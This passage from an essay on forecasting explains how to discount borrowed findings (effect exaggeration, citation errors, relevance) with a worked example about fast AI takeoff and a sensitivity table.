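When forecasters borrow the size of an effect, the obvious way to correct for exaggeration is

likely true effect = reported effect / exaggeration factor

A reported difference of 0.6 standard deviations would shrink to 0.21 or 0.08 if divided by 2.9 or 7.8, the factors that Mizuno and colleagues found for animal cognition.

This is a reasonable warning but a crude correction. The factor for a particular study depends on its power, and power depends on the true effect, which the forecaster is trying to estimate. Using an average for the field can also overcorrect. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) analysed 23,747 medical trials. The median trial had 13% power, and at that power a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. Yet a result that barely reaches significance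 typically overstates the effect by a factor of 1.7. One reason for the difference is that trials with higher power are more likely to produce significant results.

Van Zwet and colleagues prefer to shrink each result according to how strong it is. By their figures, a result two standard errors from zero should shrink by about 36%, and one four standard errors away by about 19%. Shrinking usually adds some bias in return for less noise, but *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) explains that when people pay attention only to significant results, shrinking reduces bias too. The percentages come from medicine, and nobody has worked them out for animal cognition.

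Dividing a reported effect by its expected exaggeration isn't enough when a study has very low power, because the effect may also have the wrong sign. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) repeats an example by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin of a study with 6% power. Its significant results would overstate the effect 9.7-fold on average, and 24% of them would point in the wrong direction.

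### How often people misreport their sources

All of these methods assume that the forecaster knows what the original study found. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared claims in medical texts with their cited sources. Of about 32,000 citations, 16.9% contained errors. Major errors, which usually means that the source didn't support the claim at all, made up 8.0% of all citations. An example of a minor error is writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

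The rate has not improved since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s. Jergas and Baethge estimated it at 25.4% in 2015, but got 17.0% when they reanalysed the same studies with their newer method. Articles in prestigious journals were only slightly more accurate. Another study of the same kind might find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

These figures are for medical writing, and nobody has measured the rate for essays about AI. It may well be higher, because the writers are usually further from the subject and often rely on someone else's summary. If each retelling has an 8% chance of introducing a major error, a claim has an 85% chance of avoiding one through two retellings and a 78% chance through three. This doubt is the easiest to remove, since the forecaster can usually open the original paper. Baethge and Jergas suspect that AI could make the problem worse by repeating errors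 or better by catching them.

### A case for fast takeoff

These doubts can all go into one calculation. Suppose a forecaster gives fast takeoff a probability of 30% and then reads in an essay that a small change to the brain made humans far more capable than chimpanzees. If this is true, correctly reported and relevant to AI, the forecaster would consider it four times as likely in a world where takeoff will be fast. The other inputs are:

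- 0.7 that the finding is sound. This is generous, since culture may explain much of the gap, and only about half of ordinary positive results in the social sciences replicate.
- 0.85 that the essay reports it faithfully, if it is sound. This allows for two retellings.
- 0.4 that it is relevant to AI, if it is sound and faithfully reported. This is a judgement about how far engineering resembles evolution.

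The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.238. Accepting the finding outright would multiply the odds by 4 and raise the forecast from 30% to 63%. The mixture is therefore

0.238 × 63% + 0.762 × 30% = 38%

The odds rise by a factor of only about 1.4. The forecaster would get nearly the same answer by raising the likelihood ratio of 4 to the power of 1/4.

The 0.238 has to be the forecaster's confidence after hearing about the finding. An answer of 38% seems better than the 42% that comes from averaging the likelihood ratios (0.238 × 4 + 0.762 × 1 = 1.7). Averaging would be right if 0.238 were the confidence beforehand and a worthless finding were no more likely to turn up than a good one is when takeoff will be slow. But people who already expect a fast takeoff choose which findings to cite.

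Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input | Lower value | Forecast | Higher value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (0.7) | 0.5 | 36% | 0.9 | 40% |
| Faithfully reported (0.85) | 0.7 | 36% | 1 | 39% |
| Relevant to AI (0.4) | 0.1 | 32% | 0.8 | 46% |
| Likelihood ratio (4) | 2 | 34% | 10 | 42% |
| Forecast without the finding (30%) | 10% | 15% | 50% | 57% |

The forecast depends most on the forecaster's initial belief, and of the three doubts, the one about relevance matters most. If biologists proved the finding, the forecast would rise only from 38% to 41%. If someone proved that the finding was relevant to machines, the forecast would rise to 50%. Disproving either would return the forecast to 30%. A forecaster with a spare week should therefore probably study whether evolution resembles AI research rather than study ape brains.

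### Objections

Some object that these weights are invented, so multiplying them produces a number no more reliable than a hunch. This is partly right, because the forecast ranges from 31%, with the less favourable value for the likelihood ratio and for each of the three doubts, to 67% with the more favourable values. Reporting the result as 37.9% would therefore imply too much precision.

But leaving out the weights doesn't avoid the judgement, because accepting a finding outright gives it a weight of 1 and ignoring it gives it a weight of 0. Turner and colleagues defend their method in the same way, saying that people make even stronger judgements when they throw out some studies on fairly arbitrary grounds and treat the rest as perfect. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, adds that rough probabilities from experts are unavoidable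 in risk management because doing nothing is also a choice.

A little evidence also suggests that invented weights can be stable. When Turner's four assessors worked separately, their adjusted odds ratios were 0.25, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.31. But they were colleagues who had already agreed on a list of each study's problems, and people who disagree about AI would probably differ much more over relevance. Guyatt and colleagues leave quantitative modelling of stand-in outcomes out of their core method because they expect little gain from it. A verbal rating is probably enough for many borrowed findings. Numbers are most useful for showing which doubt matters, as the table does.

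A forecaster can also easily count the same doubt twice. Suppose the forecaster starts with a likelihood ratio of 20, then lowers it to 4 because of Christiano's argument that evolution wasn't selecting for what humans turned out to be good at. If the forecaster then sets relevance at 0.4 for the same reason, the result is 38%. Counting the doubt only in the relevance gives 44%, and counting it only in the likelihood ratio gives 50%, so double-counting lowers the forecast by 6 to 12 percentage points. The same mistake can happen with a small sample if the forecaster both shrinks the effect and lowers the probability that it is real.

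Ord and colleagues avoid this by making each probability conditional on the ones before it. The forecaster should therefore judge relevance as if the finding were certainly true. This won't catch every overlap. Turner's team, for example, treated a drug's dose and its timing as separate problems and later thought they should have combined them. A forecaster can also discount too little by treating a flaw that several studies share as if each study had it independently. Turner and colleagues expected this to make their adjustment too small.

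Some people also object when discounting makes a forecast more alarming. Suppose a forecaster would give transformative AI a 60% chance by 2045 without considering any biology. The forecaster then reads that dendrites make the brain's computing rate ten thousand times higher than the top of Carlsmith's range, which would lower the chance to 30% if fully accepted. Giving the claim the same weight of 0.238 puts the forecast at 53%, so doubting the neuroscience makes AI by 2045 more likely than accepting it would.

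Discounting a finding should move a forecast towards what the forecaster would otherwise believe. That may make the forecast earlier or later, because late AI is not the default. Astral Codex Ten criticises people who noticed that Cotra's model might be wrong and concluded that they could go on expecting nothing unusual. Discounting has the largest effect when a finding is confidently reassuring. If an argument puts the chance of fast takeoff at 1% but has a 20% chance of being unsound, a forecaster who would otherwise say 30% should say about 7%.

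The main danger is that people will discount only the findings they dislike. Turner and colleagues suggest that assessors judge a study's relevance without knowing its results, and forecasters could do the same. Before reading a finding about dendrites, for example, they could write down how much weight any result should carry in their AI forecasts, then keep to that weight whatever the result.
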